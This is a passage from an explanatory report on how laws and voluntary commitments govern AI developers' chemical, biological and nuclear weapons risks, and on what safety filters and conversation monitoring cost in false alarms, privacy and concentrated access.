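Newer laws regulate AI companies directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Information that is already public in much the same form doesn't count, so the law, like the definition of uplift, covers only what the AI adds. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. However, they largely set their own limits, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

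The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess whether a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, and to keep that risk at an acceptable level. Because it includes accidents, the code covers careless users as well as malicious ones. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open models, declined to sign in 2025.

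Most other commitments are voluntary. Time reports that leading companies pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to reduce risks from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An American executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, according to Finley. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. In December Reuters reported that six companies had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check whether a company runs the tests it promised, but would need security clearance to judge whether the tests for nuclear risks are any good.

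AI companies can make voluntary promises quickly and revise them easily as the technology changes. But these companies compete with one another, and rules are most needed for those most willing to ignore their promises. A Belfer Center report on biotechnology describes safeguards on leading models as "mostly voluntary" and American governance as fragmented and slow.

### What the defences cost

A filter that blocks conversations will block some honest ones. At a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, a nuclear engineer who has ten conversations with an AI every working day would lose one about every three working days, and might switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic already lets some approved users work without the real-time filters it uses against dangerous requests, which reduces the problem for them. But a large American laboratory will get approval more easily than a student in a poor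 country with an equally good reason to ask. The Asilomar principles warn against deepening such divides.

Monitoring also means that a company searches all its users' conversations, including what they say about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions. Even when one alert in 40 is real, the other 39 flag people who have done nothing wrong, and a student living under a harsh government may have good reason to fear that someone will read her conversations. A company can limit the harm by having software review alerts before a person does, keeping records only briefly, and requiring strong evidence before it tells the police, but each of these measures makes it slightly more likely that a real plotter escapes.

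As models become more dangerous, these measures give more power to whoever decides who may use them. Anthropic limits access to its Mythos models, and Finley reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the company to keep foreigners from using its two newest ones. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that giving AI companies nuclear data as well will worsen an imbalance of power that is already too large. But publishing every model to prevent anyone from controlling them would give the same abilities to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Independent audits and a right of appeal for people who lose access would make the control less arbitrary, but it would remain just as concentrated.

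Protecting fissile material also imposes burdens, including background checks and searches, but these fall on the staff of nuclear sites instead of on everyone who uses an AI. It also doesn't require anyone to judge why a stranger is asking about uranium. If nuclear weapons were the only concern, it would be hard to justify reading millions of conversations before the worst-guarded sites had proper security. The case for monitoring is stronger when the same filters also look for people trying to make a dangerous pathogen.
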